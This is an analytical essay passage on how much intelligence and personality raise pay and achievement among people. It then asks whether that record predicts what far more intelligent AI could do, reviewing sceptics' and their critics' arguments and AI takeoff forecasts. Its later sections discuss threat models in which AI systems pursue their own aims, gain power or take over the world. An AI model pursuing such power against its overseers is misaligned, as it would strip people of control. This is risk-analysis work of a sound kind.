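*The rising return to non-cognitive skill* (Edin, Fredriksson and colleagues, 2018) found a similar reinforcement among Swedish men. *Evolving Returns to Personality* (Izadi and Tuhkuri, 2024) found almost no reinforcement between cognitive skill and extraversion in Finland, as plain multiplication predicts. Multiplication therefore describes pay better than addition, at least for the traits and the range of ability in these studies.

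However, a weakness in one trait doesn't come close to cancelling out strengths in the others. In Deming's data, being two standard deviations below average in social skill lowers pay by only about a tenth. One reason may be that people avoid jobs that require skills they lack. Deming found that workers with high cognitive and low social skills tended to go into routine occupations. Wage data also leave out people without jobs, among whom a serious weakness may do the most damage.

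In *The Labor Market Returns to Cognitive and Noncognitive Ability*, Lindqvist and Vestman (2011) studied Swedish men's employment and earnings, using the army's test of cognitive ability and its psychologists' interview ratings of non-cognitive ability. The interview lasted about 25 minutes and was partly meant to identify men who could not function in a group. Men who were unemployed or had low annual earnings tended to lack non-cognitive rather than cognitive ability. Cognitive ability was the stronger predictor of wages among skilled workers and of earnings above the median. This may mean that a man needs some reliability and emotional stability to keep any job, and that intelligence counts for more once he has a good one.

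### The value of each trait changes over time

From 1992 to 2013, wages for Swedish men around 40 were on average about 11% higher per SD of cognitive ability and about 10% higher per SD of the interview rating. These averages hide a large change over time, so the table shows how much one SD of each trait added to pay at the start and end of each study. The studies measured the traits differently, so comparing years is safer than comparing countries.

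| Country and trait | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| United States, cognitive skill | 20% (late 1980s and early 1990s) | 15% (2004–2012) |
| United States, social skill | 2.0% | 3.7% |
| Sweden, interview rating, private sector | 7% (1992) | 14% (2013) |
| Finland, cognitive skill | 18% (2001) | 13% (2015) |
| Finland, extraversion | 2.5% | 7.5% |
| Finland, conscientiousness | about 5% | about 5% |

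The Finnish percentages are approximate because Izadi and Tuhkuri report the logarithm of earnings. In Sweden, the return to cognitive ability rose in the late 1990s and fell somewhat after 2000.

Deming suggests that computers have taken over some of the work that needs cognitive skill, while dealing with other people has been harder to automate. Between 1980 and 2012, jobs that required a lot of social skill grew by 11.8 percentage points as a share of American employment, while jobs that needed mathematics but little social skill shrank by 3.3 points. Edin and colleagues likewise found that the Swedish interview rating gained value fastest, relative to cognitive ability, where companies had moved more work abroad or invested more in information technology.

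Researchers disagree about who has benefited. *The Growing Importance of Social Skills for Labor Market Outcomes* (Kim and Kwon, 2024) found that the American increase was largely confined to college-educated people, and in Sweden the gains were largest among the highest-paid. In Finland, low earners gained most, mainly because extraverted men became more likely to have a job. Izadi and Tuhkuri point out that the rise among Sweden's highest-paid came before 2001, when their own data begin, so the two Nordic results may describe different periods.

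Even among men, the return to ability can change over time. The pay premium for scoring one standard deviation higher on the Finnish army's test fell by more than a quarter in 14 years, although the questions stayed the same.

The Finnish study also shows that "personality" is too broad a term, because different traits were related to education and work in different ways. Conscientious men earned more, but not when compared with men who had the same number of years of education, which suggests that they earned more because they had studied longer. Extraverted men had less education than others but still did well at work.

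### Personality or intelligence?

In 2016 the economists Borghans, Golsteyn, Heckman and Humphries suggested that personality predicts important life outcomes better than intelligence does. Zisman and Ganzach (2022), in *The claim that personality is more important than intelligence*, tried to replicate this with six data sets covering 25,600 people, including two that the 2016 paper had used. The table shows how much of the variation in people's outcomes personality and intelligence each explained, on average.

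| Outcome | Intelligence | Personality |
|---|---|---|
| Education completed | 23% | 5% |
| Grades | 23% | 2% |
| Pay | 8% | 4% |

Zisman and Ganzach concluded that others had greatly exaggerated the importance of personality. Their case is strong for education but weaker for pay. Explaining 8% of the variance corresponds to a correlation of 0.28, which is not much larger than the 0.20 that corresponds to 4%.

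Golsteyn, Heckman and Humphries (2022), in *Comment on "The claim that personality is more important than intelligence"*, replied that the replication had focused on one finding and ignored their main message. The original paper was mostly about what grades and achievement tests measure, and argued that both reflect personality as well as intelligence. They also attributed the conflicting results to differences in the tests, the people studied and the testing conditions. Researchers who use a test of learned material to measure intelligence may attribute some of the effects of diligence to intelligence.

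How researchers measure personality also matters. The psychologists' ratings in Sweden predict wages nearly as well as the cognitive test does, and together they explain 23% of the variation in wages, on top of what age and year explain. In Zisman and Ganzach's data, intelligence and personality would explain only about 12% of the variation in pay even if the two did not overlap. Some of the difference is probably because the Swedish data cover men of almost the same age in one country and include accurate wage records. But an experienced interviewer may also notice things that people do not report in a questionnaire.

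Whether intelligence or another trait matters more for achievement probably depends on the group, because selecting people for a trait leaves little variation in it and so hides its effect (range restriction). Among people with nearly the same intelligence, almost all differences in success must come from other factors.

### What separated scientific leaders from their fellow students

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth also follows such a group. In 1992 it surveyed 714 first- and second-year graduate students in science, mathematics and engineering at American universities ranked in the top 15 for their field. In *Who Shines Most Among the Brightest?*, McCabe, Lubinski and Benbow (2020) looked up what the students had achieved by about age 50 and counted 152 (21%) as leaders, mostly because they had tenure at a research-intensive university, at least 75 publications, at least 20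 patents or at least $2.75 million in research grants. Senior executives of Fortune 500 companies and senior government officials also qualified.

The leaders' scores on the entrance exam for graduate school were not significantly higher than those of the other students. This is weak evidence about whether ability mattered, because the exam was far too easy for these students. About 30% of the men got full marks in mathematics, and in more recent figures full marks is only the 92nd percentile among Americans applying to graduate school. The SAT results at 13 are better evidence, and they do show differences in later achievement within the top 1%.

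As students, the leaders had described themselves as more confident and dominant than the others had. McCabe and colleagues showed the results to the psychologist Robert Hogan, who doubted that these traits were the main reason for the leaders' success. He thought it more likely that a shortage of them had held some of the others back, as Shockley's model would predict.

The clearest difference was in working hours. The study has these for about three-quarters of the group, from a survey in their mid-thirties.

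| Hours per week | Male leaders | Other men | Female leaders | Other women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked | 56.5 | 49.4 | 51.9 | 46.0 |
| Willing to work in an ideal job | 57.9 | 53.2 | 52.3 | 46.4 |

The male leaders worked seven more hours a week than the other men. Over 25 years, that would amount to about three and a half more years of work at the other men's pace. This is a substantial advantage, but if output rose in proportion to hours, it would be only 14% higher. To account for much of the gap between a leader and a typical graduate of the same department, long hours would have to bring further advantages, such as an early grant that leads to others.

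Long hours were not enough either. If hours follow the normal curve, about one in five of the other men worked more than the average male leader. The other men outnumbered the male leaders by nearly three to one, so they would make up more than half of all the men who worked that much.

Success may have caused some of the difference in hours. By their mid-thirties, many future leaders probably already had university posts that required long hours. The records from graduate school, before any of them had such a post, only partly support the idea that leaders had always worked harder. Future female leaders spent 58 hours a week on research and study, compared with 51 for the other women. The men did not differ significantly in those hours, although the future leaders among them spent about four fewer hours a week on leisure.

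How much people work also depends on their circumstances. About 26% of the men but only 16% of the women became leaders. The women were more interested in part-time work, and McCabe and colleagues note that parenthood demands more of women. In their mid-thirties, 64% of the male leaders had children, compared with 48% of the female leaders.

Some of the students who did not become scientific leaders ran start-up companies, others taught or managed, and a few were leaders outside science. McCabe and colleagues conclude that some people would have to sacrifice too much to become scientific leaders. A study that counts only publications, patents and posts will record that choice as lower achievement.

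### Complements outside the person

Economists call something a complement to ability if it makes ability more productive and if ability yields little without it. Effort is one example, but many complements are not personal qualities.

The need for schooling is the easiest to see in the data. When Edin and colleagues compared Swedish men with the same level of education, the wage gain from one SD of cognitive ability fell from 11.4% to 6.6%, while the gain from the interview rating fell only from 9.8% to 7.9%. This suggests that about two-fifths of the financial benefit of cognitive ability comes through education, though the share may be smaller because comparing people with equal education tends to understate ability's direct contribution. A country that closed its universities to some of its ablest people would therefore lose much of what their ability could produce.

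Money matters most when ideas are expensive to test. One reader of the blog post about Shockley points out that "ability to work on it" includes finding the money, and that this factor can also be zero. A theorist may need only a salary, but an experimental physicist without a laboratory cannot show that a good idea works.

Colleagues can supply abilities that a person lacks. In Deming's model, workers divide up tasks according to what each does best, and social skill reduces the time they lose in coordinating. Suppose Anna needs one day for an analysis and four for a report, while Ben needs four days for an analysis and one for a report. Working alone, each finishes one analysis and one report in a five-day week, so between them they complete two sets. If Anna does all the analyses and Ben all the reports, they complete five. If coordinating takes each of them one day a week, they complete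 four, and if it takes three days, they complete two, the same as working alone. If both worked twice as fast, each day spent coordinating would reduce their output by two sets instead of one. This is why social skill benefits able workers more in the model.

Deming also cites an experiment by Anita Woolley and colleagues (2010), who randomly assigned people to groups and gave the groups various tasks. Groups whose members were better at reading other people's emotions performed better, even after the researchers accounted for the members' average intelligence.

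Shockley's own career shows both sides of this. He developed the transistor with two colleagues, then tried to claim sole credit for it. In 1957, the year he published his paper on productivity, eight of the scientists and engineers at his new semiconductor company resigned, largely because of how he managed them. They founded a competitor, Fairchild Semiconductor, which became far more successful than his.

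How much a person benefits from the same ability can depend on timing. In the early 1990s, Swedish men in their mid-thirties gained noticeably less from high cognitive scores than slightly older men. Edin and colleagues suspect that the unemployment crisis that began around 1990 especially hurt able people early in their careers. In Finland, by contrast, both cognitive and non-cognitive skills briefly mattered more for having a job during the 2009 recession.

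Luck also multiplies ability, since a lucky break is worth more to someone able to use it. People can improve their chances of a lucky break by trying more often. According to the blog post about Shockley, the researcher with the most grants at the author's university had also had the most applications rejected. If each application has a 10% chance of success and the results are independent, someone who applies ten times has a 65% chance of winning at least one grant. A better scientist who has a 20% chance each time but gives up after three applications has a 49% chance.

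## Does the record of very intelligent people tell us what to expect of AI?

If people need money, colleagues, effort and luck to turn intelligence into achievement, machines may need such things too. Sceptics about very powerful AI have made this argument in several forms, which share a common structure:

1. Among people, great intelligence brings only limited achievement and power.
2. The causes are general, so they would limit any intelligent agent.
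3. AI systems far more intelligent than people would therefore meet the same limits.

One can accept the records of chief executives and gifted children but still doubt that extreme intelligence would bring AI only limited success, by arguing that what holds clever people back is peculiar to humans. Sceptics can also easily overstate how little intelligence contributes to success, because the most intelligent people would rarely be the most successful even if intelligence mattered a great deal. They therefore need to show that extra ability brings small gains, not just that few geniuses hold high office.

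### How sceptics have put the argument

In 2017 François Chollet, creator of the machine-learning library Keras, published an essay arguing against the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which an AI designs a better AI, which designs a better one still. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute quotes and answers it passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet argued that if the brain alone determined how well someone solves problems, people with extremely high IQs would solve problems thought unsolvable and take over the world, but they do neither.

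Chollet argued that intelligence depends on its surroundings. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have spoken one language of fewer than 5,000 words and never learned to read. Most of what we call human intelligence lies in books, tools and institutions, so improving a single brain is like speeding up a factory's conveyor belt without changing anything else. He concluded that an AI with a superhuman brain, placed in a human body today, would probably achieve no more than a smart person.

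Chollet has since made a different argument, which Towell quotes and mostly rejects in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*. On this view, intelligence is a conversion ratio, presumably of experience into skill, and it can't be better than optimal. Raising it is like making a ball rounder, in that further work changes little once the ball is nearly spherical. This would limit intelligence even in ideal surroundings, but the lives of very intelligent people don't show how close the ratio already is to optimal.

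Katja Grace offered more evidence in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). ("X-risk" means existential risk, such as human extinction.) People with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Politicians are only somewhat cleverer than the people they represent, and Mensa, a society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world. Grace adds that many people who become rich and famous through mental skill, such as comedians and songwriters, do so by displaying it, and that engineers and scientists, who use it to make decisions, become rich and famous less often. She says this may only reflect which fields have winner-takes-all markets, and Rosen's account of superstars suggests the same.

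Mensa, one of the examples on her list, is a social club that most eligible people never join, so its lack of influence is almost no evidence. The income figures are better evidence, because they show that 30 IQ points bring a useful gain but nothing like power.

Grace also argues that most of people's power comes from shared knowledge. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who may struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, with Bob, an average American today who can order drinks from across the ocean. One person adds almost nothing to a society's technology, so someone twice as clever gets a larger share of what everyone else can buy, not technology that is twice as good. The Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it. An AI somewhat cleverer than any human might likewise speed up one project without outdoing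 society as a whole.

Grace considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern. She suspects that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing shared knowledge and at coordinating.

### Leaders and long-range plans

In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman start from the finding by Dal Bó and colleagues that Swedish doctors and economists outscore members of parliament and the chiefs of large companies. They argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers.

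They explain the modest scores by how far ahead leaders have to plan. An engineer can test a bridge design before anyone builds it, but a company's ten-year strategy depends on the choices of many other people. They compare this with weather forecasting, where complex models beat simple ones for some days ahead and then lose their advantage. In a chaotic system, small errors grow until the forecast is useless. If the error doubles every two days, measuring today's weather 1,000 times more accurately extends the useful forecast by only about 20 days, because ten doublings multiply the error by about 1,000.

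Barak and Edelman therefore expect AI to surpass people at software, hacking and parts of science, but to have little advantage as a chief executive. They doubt that a firm run entirely by AI would easily beat one led by a human with AI engineers and advisers.

The explanation is more persuasive than the evidence for it. About one Swedish man in 8,600 runs a large company, which puts these chief executives 3.7 SD above the mean in success on a normal curve. They would average 3 SD above the mean in cognitive ability only if ability and success correlated at about 0.8. At a correlation of 0.4, which would still make ability very important, they would average about 1.5 SD. Their actual average of 1 SD doesn't show that ability matters less in jobs with longer horizons. Doctors may score higher simply because medical schools select on grades.

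A reader of the essay also objected that scientists, too, plan far ahead. Richard Hamilton worked out a programme for proving the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, long before anyone knew it would succeed, and Grigori Perelman later completed the proof.

### Power as distinct from intelligence

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but are nothing like a separate species. They distinguish capability from power and attribute human power to the use of tools rather than raw intelligence. People today have much the same brains as their ancestors but can do far more. On this view, we could measure an AI's abilities perfectly and still not know how much it could change the world.

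Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) apply this to the pace of change in a later essay, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that people and organisations will adapt more slowly. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They also criticise people who treat such an obstacle as the end of the discussion instead of asking whether trials could be made faster.

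This version depends least on the record of clever people, because trials would take years whether or not geniuses tended to become presidents. It is also the most limited claim, since an obstacle that slows a change may not prevent it.

### Is the human range too narrow to tell?

The best-known reply is that people are too alike to show what a much greater intelligence could do. Yudkowsky (2008), in *My Childhood Role Model*, writes that the village idiot and Einstein, who seem to mark the two ends of the scale of intelligence, have brains of the same design. They differ far less from each other than either does from a chimpanzee.

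MIRI's reply to Chollet adds a reason from genetics. Suppose a new mental ability needed ten genes, each carried by half the population. Only about one person in 1,000 would have all ten, too few for natural selection to favour the genes strongly. Complex abilities can therefore evolve only if almost everyone has nearly all the genes they require, so Einstein could not have had much mental machinery that other people lack. His brain also wasn't 100 times larger than theirs or 10,000 times faster. An AI might differ from people in all these ways.

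One reply is that even if the human evidence is right, it doesn't transfer to AI. Yudkowsky draws a parallel with chimpanzees. The cleverest chimpanzees don't build rockets, but it would be a mistake to infer that no human can walk on the Moon.

He also argues that the modest power of human geniuses is weak evidence about AI, because we would expect it whether or not vastly superhuman AI could be enormously powerful. Suppose we thought it 90% likely if such AI could be that powerful, and 99% likely if it could not. Someone who began with even odds would, after looking at the human record, favour the sceptics by only 52 to 48. Sceptics can answer that 90% is too high, because if power rose steeply with intelligence everywhere, we should see some of that rise among people.

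Grace disputes that the human range is narrow. In chess, the best and worst human players are about 2,000 rating points apart, while rough guesses put an amateur 400 to 2,800 points above someone who moves at random. Computers reached amateur level in the 1950s but did not beat the world champion until 1997, so they took four decades to cross the human range. However, chess skill depends only modestly on intelligence, so people can differ enormously in chess skill without differing much in intelligence.

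*Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by the writer Gwern, argues from the narrow range of human ability that returns to intelligence are steep. People differ little in reaction time, and most can repeat between three and seven digits backwards. Yet these small differences are associated with large differences in people's chances of becoming rich, doing leading research or going to prison. *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* similarly argues that Einstein reasoned only a little better than other leading physicists but accomplished far more. If so, the human record points to high returns, which casts doubt on the sceptics' first premise.

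It is hard to say what counts as a small difference in intelligence. Someone who can repeat seven digits backwards manages more than twice as many as someone who can repeat three, but intelligence has no natural unit that would tell us whether that difference is large. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* questions whether we can rank people and machines on a single scale at all. A system might do superbly on an IQ test and still fail at tasks that seem obvious to us. These problems make the distance between a chimpanzee and Einstein hard to define, although humans have done things that chimpanzees have not, such as travelling to the Moon.

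### Brains or culture?

Sceptics respond to the comparison with chimpanzees by attributing most of humans' advantage to culture. Barak and Edelman suggest that people's ability to pass on knowledge matters more than the difference in individual intelligence between the two species. They argue that Newton achieved more than Archimedes because he lived later and had more to build on, not because he was cleverer. Grace adds that some of the small differences between human and chimpanzee brains may help people communicate. If the sceptics are right, AI developers have no reason to expect a sudden leap from improving a system's reasoning slightly beyond ours.

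People with brains like ours lived as hunter-gatherers for most of our species' history, so the brain alone was clearly not enough to produce civilisation. But it was necessary, because chimpanzees have had just as much time and have built up very little. MIRI points out in reply that people developed civilisation themselves, with no outside teachers. Most plausibly, brains and culture multiply each other's effects, in which case it makes little sense to ask which of them put people on the Moon.

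Culture may not hold AI back in any case. A child needs about 20 years to absorb part of what earlier generations learned, while developers can train an AI on a large share of everything people have written. Grace cautions that people also learn from habits, customs and working alongside others, little of which is written down, but she expects AI systems to gain access to much of that too.

Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample is AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go. No human could reinvent centuries of Go strategy alone and then beat the best players, but the program did so in three days. This refutes any general rule that the best human performance marks the limit of what one mind can do, but it doesn't settle what happens outside games. Barak and Edelman note that such programs can return to an earlier position and try another move, which nobody can do with a company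 or a country.

### Rivals who are nearly as clever

Another reply is that clever people achieve so little power because they compete with others who are almost as clever. As Yudkowsky remarks, everyone we deal with socially is another human. In a country of 300 million, about 9,500 people would have an IQ above 160, so a brilliant chief executive's competitors can hire equally brilliant advisers. They can also copy good ideas they could not have thought of themselves. An AI far beyond every human would have no such rivals. People could not hire someone to match it, just as chimpanzees cannot hire an engineer to keep up with us.

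Barak and Edelman answer that an AI pursuing its own long-term plans would face people equipped with other AI systems. The gap between the two sides might then be quite small. Chess, an example they raise themselves, is a reason to be careful about relying on this. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a human and a computer could beat computers playing alone. Major tournaments for such teams seem to have ended once programs improved, presumably because the human had nothing left to add. If the same happened in business or war, protection would have to come from AI systems that reliably served people rather than from human judgement.

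Sceptics also doubt that a much more intelligent being will always control a less intelligent one. Barak and Edelman challenge anyone who believes in superhuman persuasion to talk a dog into giving up a bone. But people decide where dogs live, what they eat and whether they breed, so a dog that keeps its bone is still largely under human control. Grace gives a better example in observing that elephants do not rule gnats, which shows that an intelligent animal may lack the means or any reason to control a simpler one.

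### Copies and speed

Software can be copied, whereas von Neumann could work on only one problem at a time and his skill died with him. According to *Complexity no Bar to AI*, producing a world-champion Go player requires millions of children to choose from and at least 15 years of training, but a trained program can be copied to another computer. Millions of copies might transform society even if none was cleverer than a person. This argument is consistent with the whole record of human genius, because no genius could make copies of himself or herself.

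Grace largely accepts the principle. She thinks AI systems whose combined ability slightly exceeds von Neumann's probably could not take over the world, while systems equal to a million human civilisations probably could. She says it is an empirical question where we should expect to be between these two cases. The answer also depends on how much of the AI systems' work serves their own aims rather than the tasks people give them.

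Adding more minds does not increase ability proportionately either. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against thousands of people who discussed their moves online. Yudkowsky blames their loss on the slowness of human speech, and AI systems could exchange information much faster. But copies of one system would probably share its mistakes, so a thousand of them might be no better than one at noticing an error.

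Speed raises a similar problem. An AI that thought 1,000 times as fast as a person could do a year's thinking in under nine hours, but experiments would not run any faster. Yudkowsky guesses that speeding up AI researchers' brains by a factor of 1,000 might speed up their field by a factor of 50. That would imply that only about 2% of the time the work now takes is spent on anything other than thinking. If the share were 10%, the field would speed up by a factor of less than 10.

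The share is surely much larger in medicine. If a drug took ten years to reach patients and six of those were trials, even instant thinking would save only four years. Kapoor and colleagues have such obstacles in mind. Yudkowsky replies that intelligent agents look for ways round obstacles, which is why the world economy kept growing instead of running out of wheat in the Middle Ages. For example, a cleverer researcher might choose better drugs to test and so need fewer trials. How far intelligence could get round such obstacles differs from field to field, and we can't learn it from human careers.

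### Small advantages that add up

*Complexity no Bar to AI* answers a claim from computer science that many important problems get so much harder as they grow that even a brilliant AI could solve only slightly larger ones than people can. Gwern argues that a slight advantage can bring a large reward. An investor who earns 1% a year more than the market can make a fortune. One of the best chess programs of 2016 was rated 476 points above the peak rating of Magnus Carlsen, then the world champion. With that lead, it would be expected to win about 94% of games against him and 99.8% of five-game matches.

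Gwern thinks human lives work in a similar way. On this view, intelligence has little effect on any one decision, but its benefits accumulate over decades while good and bad luck tend to cancel out. This is partly a criticism of the human evidence, because a study of people early in their careers will understate how much ability eventually helps.

AI could gain more than people do from the same small advantage because it could act more often. An advantage that grows by 1% a year becomes about 1.5 times as large over a 40-year career. An AI that could act ten times as often would fit 400 rounds of 1% growth into the same period, and its advantage would become about 54 times as large, provided that each round was as productive as a year of human work.

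Sceptics can answer that people's advantages have had time to compound too, yet most members of the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth had not become eminent by 50. Competitors may catch up, and people spend part of what they gain.

Grace raises a harder problem for this reply. Suppose Charlotte is more intelligent than David, but David has more money and allies. If advantages grow over time, that may be a reason to expect David to pull further ahead. A further argument is needed to show that intelligence will eventually outweigh every other kind of advantage, and Grace knows of no reason to think it will. At present, people own the property and hold the offices, and an AI's earnings go to its owner. Compounding could therefore make the owners of AI very powerful while leaving the AI with little power of its own.

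### Minds, circumstances or an unpredictable world

These exchanges reflect a disagreement about what limits clever people. The limits may lie in the human mind. People think slowly, forget most of what they read, and can hold only a few things in mind at once. If these limits stop a mathematician from proving more theorems, a better mind should prove more. The results for gifted children and Olympiad contestants fit this view, since achievement in science and mathematics keeps rising with ability as far as the tests can measure.

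Another explanation is that people's circumstances limit what they achieve, as the careers of Olympiad contestants from poor countries suggest. An AI would face the same limits as long as people withheld money, authority and access from it. But people might grant it these, perhaps because a capable system would be more profitable with them. The human record can show how much these resources matter, but we can't use it to predict who will give them to AI.

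The last possibility is that the world is too unpredictable for great intelligence to be of much use. This is the sceptics' strongest argument, because it is the only one of these limits that would apply automatically to every agent, however it was built. But unpredictability limits prediction more than control. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes a remark attributed to von Neumann, that we shall predict the stable processes and control the unstable ones. A gardener who can't forecast a frost can still build a greenhouse. An AI could also revise its plans as events unfolded, and if it noticed changes sooner than its rivals, it might not need to predict further ahead than they do.

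The balance between these limits must vary from one kind of work to another. Human lives are a poor way to measure it, because every genius on record had a human brain, lived among human rivals and dealt with the same unpredictable world, and nobody has been able to change one of these while keeping the others fixed. The contest that Barak and Edelman imagine would be a better test. If both firms had the same money, legal rights and AI engineers, and the one led by an AI repeatedly did better, the most likely explanation would be that the human leader's mind had been limiting the other firm.

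## Can the gains from ability among people be extrapolated to a far larger gap?

Nobody has run such a contest, so forecasts about machines far more intelligent than people often extrapolate from differences among people. The ablest children in the studies described earlier were about 4 SD above the mean. For a hypothetical AI 10 SD above the mean, a forecaster would have to decide what that distance means and how much it would add to achievement, and couldn't determine either from human test scores.

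### What would 10 SD above the mean be?

An IQ score is a rank among people, so the scale doesn't extend beyond the most intelligent person. If scores followed the normal curve all the way up, the most intelligent of the world's eight billion people would be about 6.3 SD above the mean, an IQ of about 195. An IQ of 250, which is 10 SD above the mean, would belong to one person in about 10²³, and 10²³ is roughly a trillion times the number of people who have ever lived.

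One could instead take an ability with a natural unit and extend the pattern seen among people. Suppose the average person solves 100 puzzles an hour and someone 1 SD above average solves 115. If each SD adds 15 puzzles, someone at +3 SD solves 145 and an AI at +10 SD solves 250. If each SD multiplies the number by 1.15, the person at +3 SD solves 152 and the AI 405. The two rules give similar results for people, but the AI is 2.5 times as fast as average under the first and about 4 times as fast under the second.

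The relation between ability and achievement adds uncertainty. The table shows three invented curves, where x is the number of standard deviations above the mean and the other numbers are points of achievement.

| Curve | Formula | Average | +1 SD | +2 SD | +3 SD | +10 SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levelling off | 150 − 51 × 0.8ˣ | 99 | 109 | 117 | 124 | 145 |
| Steady | 99 + 9x | 99 | 108 | 117 | 126 | 189 |
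| Exponential | 98 + 4 × 2ˣ | 102 | 106 | 114 | 130 | 4,194 |

Up to +3 SD, the curves never differ by more than 6 points. If the achievements of equally able people had an SD of 60 points, the average for 100 people would typically be off by about 6, so 100 people at each level would be too few to distinguish the curves reliably. But at +10 SD, the exponential curve is 29 times as high as the one that levels off.

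A much bigger study could distinguish between these three curves. It still couldn't rule out a curve that rises steadily to +7 SD and then levels off or turns sharply upwards, because nobody scores that high.

### Extending "research taste" beyond the best researchers

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, have extrapolated anyway. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimated how long it would take to get from an AI that can do all of a company's programming to one that far surpasses people at every mental task. They expected programming to become so fast and cheap that computing power for experiments would limit progress. Progress would then depend heavily on research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from the results.

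In one survey, people who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all friends of the surveyors, estimated how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. The median of the eight answers was 6.25 times faster. For research taste alone, leaving out engineering skill, the median was 3.25 times.

The forecast has four stages. The last column shows how much faster AI software would improve than if people did the research without AI.

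| Stage | What the AI can do | Speed of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Matches the best programmer, but faster and in many copies | 5 times |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Matches the best AI researcher, but faster and in many copies | 25 times |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Surpasses the best researcher by twice as much as the best surpasses the median | 250 times |
| Artificial superintelligence | Surpasses the best professional in every field by a similar margin | 2,000 times |

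The increase from 25 to 250 comes from the survey. Kokotajlo and Lifland express the gap between researchers as a ratio, so "twice as much" means multiplying by 3.25 twice, or by about 10 in total.

This rule makes the curve exponential, but other rules fit the survey equally well. On a scale where the median researcher has a taste of 1 and the best has 3.25, the step between them is 2.25. If the next two steps also added 2.25 each, the AI would have a taste of 7.75, and progress would be about 60 times as fast as with people alone. If each step added half as much as the one before, progress would be about 38 times as fast. The survey covers only the step from the median researcher to the best, so we can't use it to choose between 38, 60 and 250.

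Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that there is a lot of room above the best researchers because they see no sharp flattening at the top of the human range. They also think it would be a strange coincidence if the limit lay exactly at the level of the best living person. That is a good reason to expect some room, but it doesn't show how much. They acknowledge this, comparing forecasters to a caveman who wades into the sea until he can no longer stand and wonders how deep it gets miles from shore.

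The ratio of 3.25 is also uncertain. It comes from eight people's impressions, and researchers often get a reputation for good taste because their experiments worked, which is partly luck. But companies such as OpenAI hire selectively, so taste probably varies much more among AI researchers in general than within one company.

The group replaced this forecast with a more detailed model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). In this model, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher, so each SD multiplies taste by about 1.5. At that rate, an AI 10 SD above the median would have about 70 times the median researcher's taste, but the model also includes an upper limit that slows the growth.

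AI research then keeps accelerating only if AI's taste improves faster than good ideas become harder to find. In the newer model, with one forecaster's median settings, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the one before if taste were the only thing improving. In the older model, each doubling took about 30% less time than the one before. If the first doubling took a year, ten doublings would take 26 years at the newer rate and just over three at the older one. However, the doublings do get faster in 38% of the newer model's simulations.

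### How much do the guesses matter?

*A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, criticises the newer model for being complex and sensitive to a few assumptions. The newer model has 33 parameters. One governs whether the length of tasks AI can complete grows faster than exponentially, and changing it could move the date of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

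A later criticism, ronbodkin's LessWrong essay *AI Takeoff* (2026), divides taste into two skills. One is judging which small experiments will still work on a large scale, which AI can practise because the results soon show whether it was right. The other is judging whether a better test score means a more useful system, which is harder to check. In the AI Futures forecast, AI's taste improves by 3 SD for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. If the harder skill improves by only 0.5 SD, AI that matches the top experts in nearly everything arrives in February 2029 instead of June 2027.

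The AI Futures forecasters have become more confident of rapid progress. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines among them, gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) reports that by November all of them thought one was likely to arrive in 2027. They changed their minds after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI.

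Outsiders can't fully check that estimate. Salvaggio (2026) points out in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted the evidence METR had found most useful. Even if the estimate is right, it describes AI that works alongside human researchers. It is a good reason to expect superhuman AI researchers sooner, but much weaker evidence about how far their taste could exceed that of the best people.

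### Starting from the bottlenecks

In the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggests instead asking how much adding intelligence would help if everything else stayed the same. He calls the answer the marginal returns to intelligence, because economists ask the same question about inputs such as labor and equipment. An air force that is short of planes, for example, gains little from training more pilots. The essay lists five things that could limit the returns to intelligence.

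| Limit | Example |
|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at a fixed pace, so experiments on them take time |
| Need for data | Particle physicists have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them |
| Complexity | Nobody can predict a chaotic system very far ahead |
| Constraints from people | Regulation and public fears have held back nuclear power |
| Physical laws | Nothing can travel faster than light |

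Amodei expects most of these limits to matter less over time. An AI can't make a mouse grow faster, but it might develop a test on cells that replaces the mouse. It could also help build the instruments that collect missing data. Only the laws of physics are completely fixed. Amodei predicts that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years, a speed-up of about ten times. *Takeoff Forecast* gives much larger speed-ups of 250 and 2,000 times for its last two stages, but those are for software, where experiments run on computers.

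Suppose researchers spend half of a ten-month project thinking and half waiting for experiments. Even if they could think infinitely fast, the project would still take five months, so its speed would only double.

Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that better thinking also reduces the number of experiments a project needs. In general, for a project that is half thinking and half experiments:

speed-up = 1 / (0.5/k + 0.5/m)

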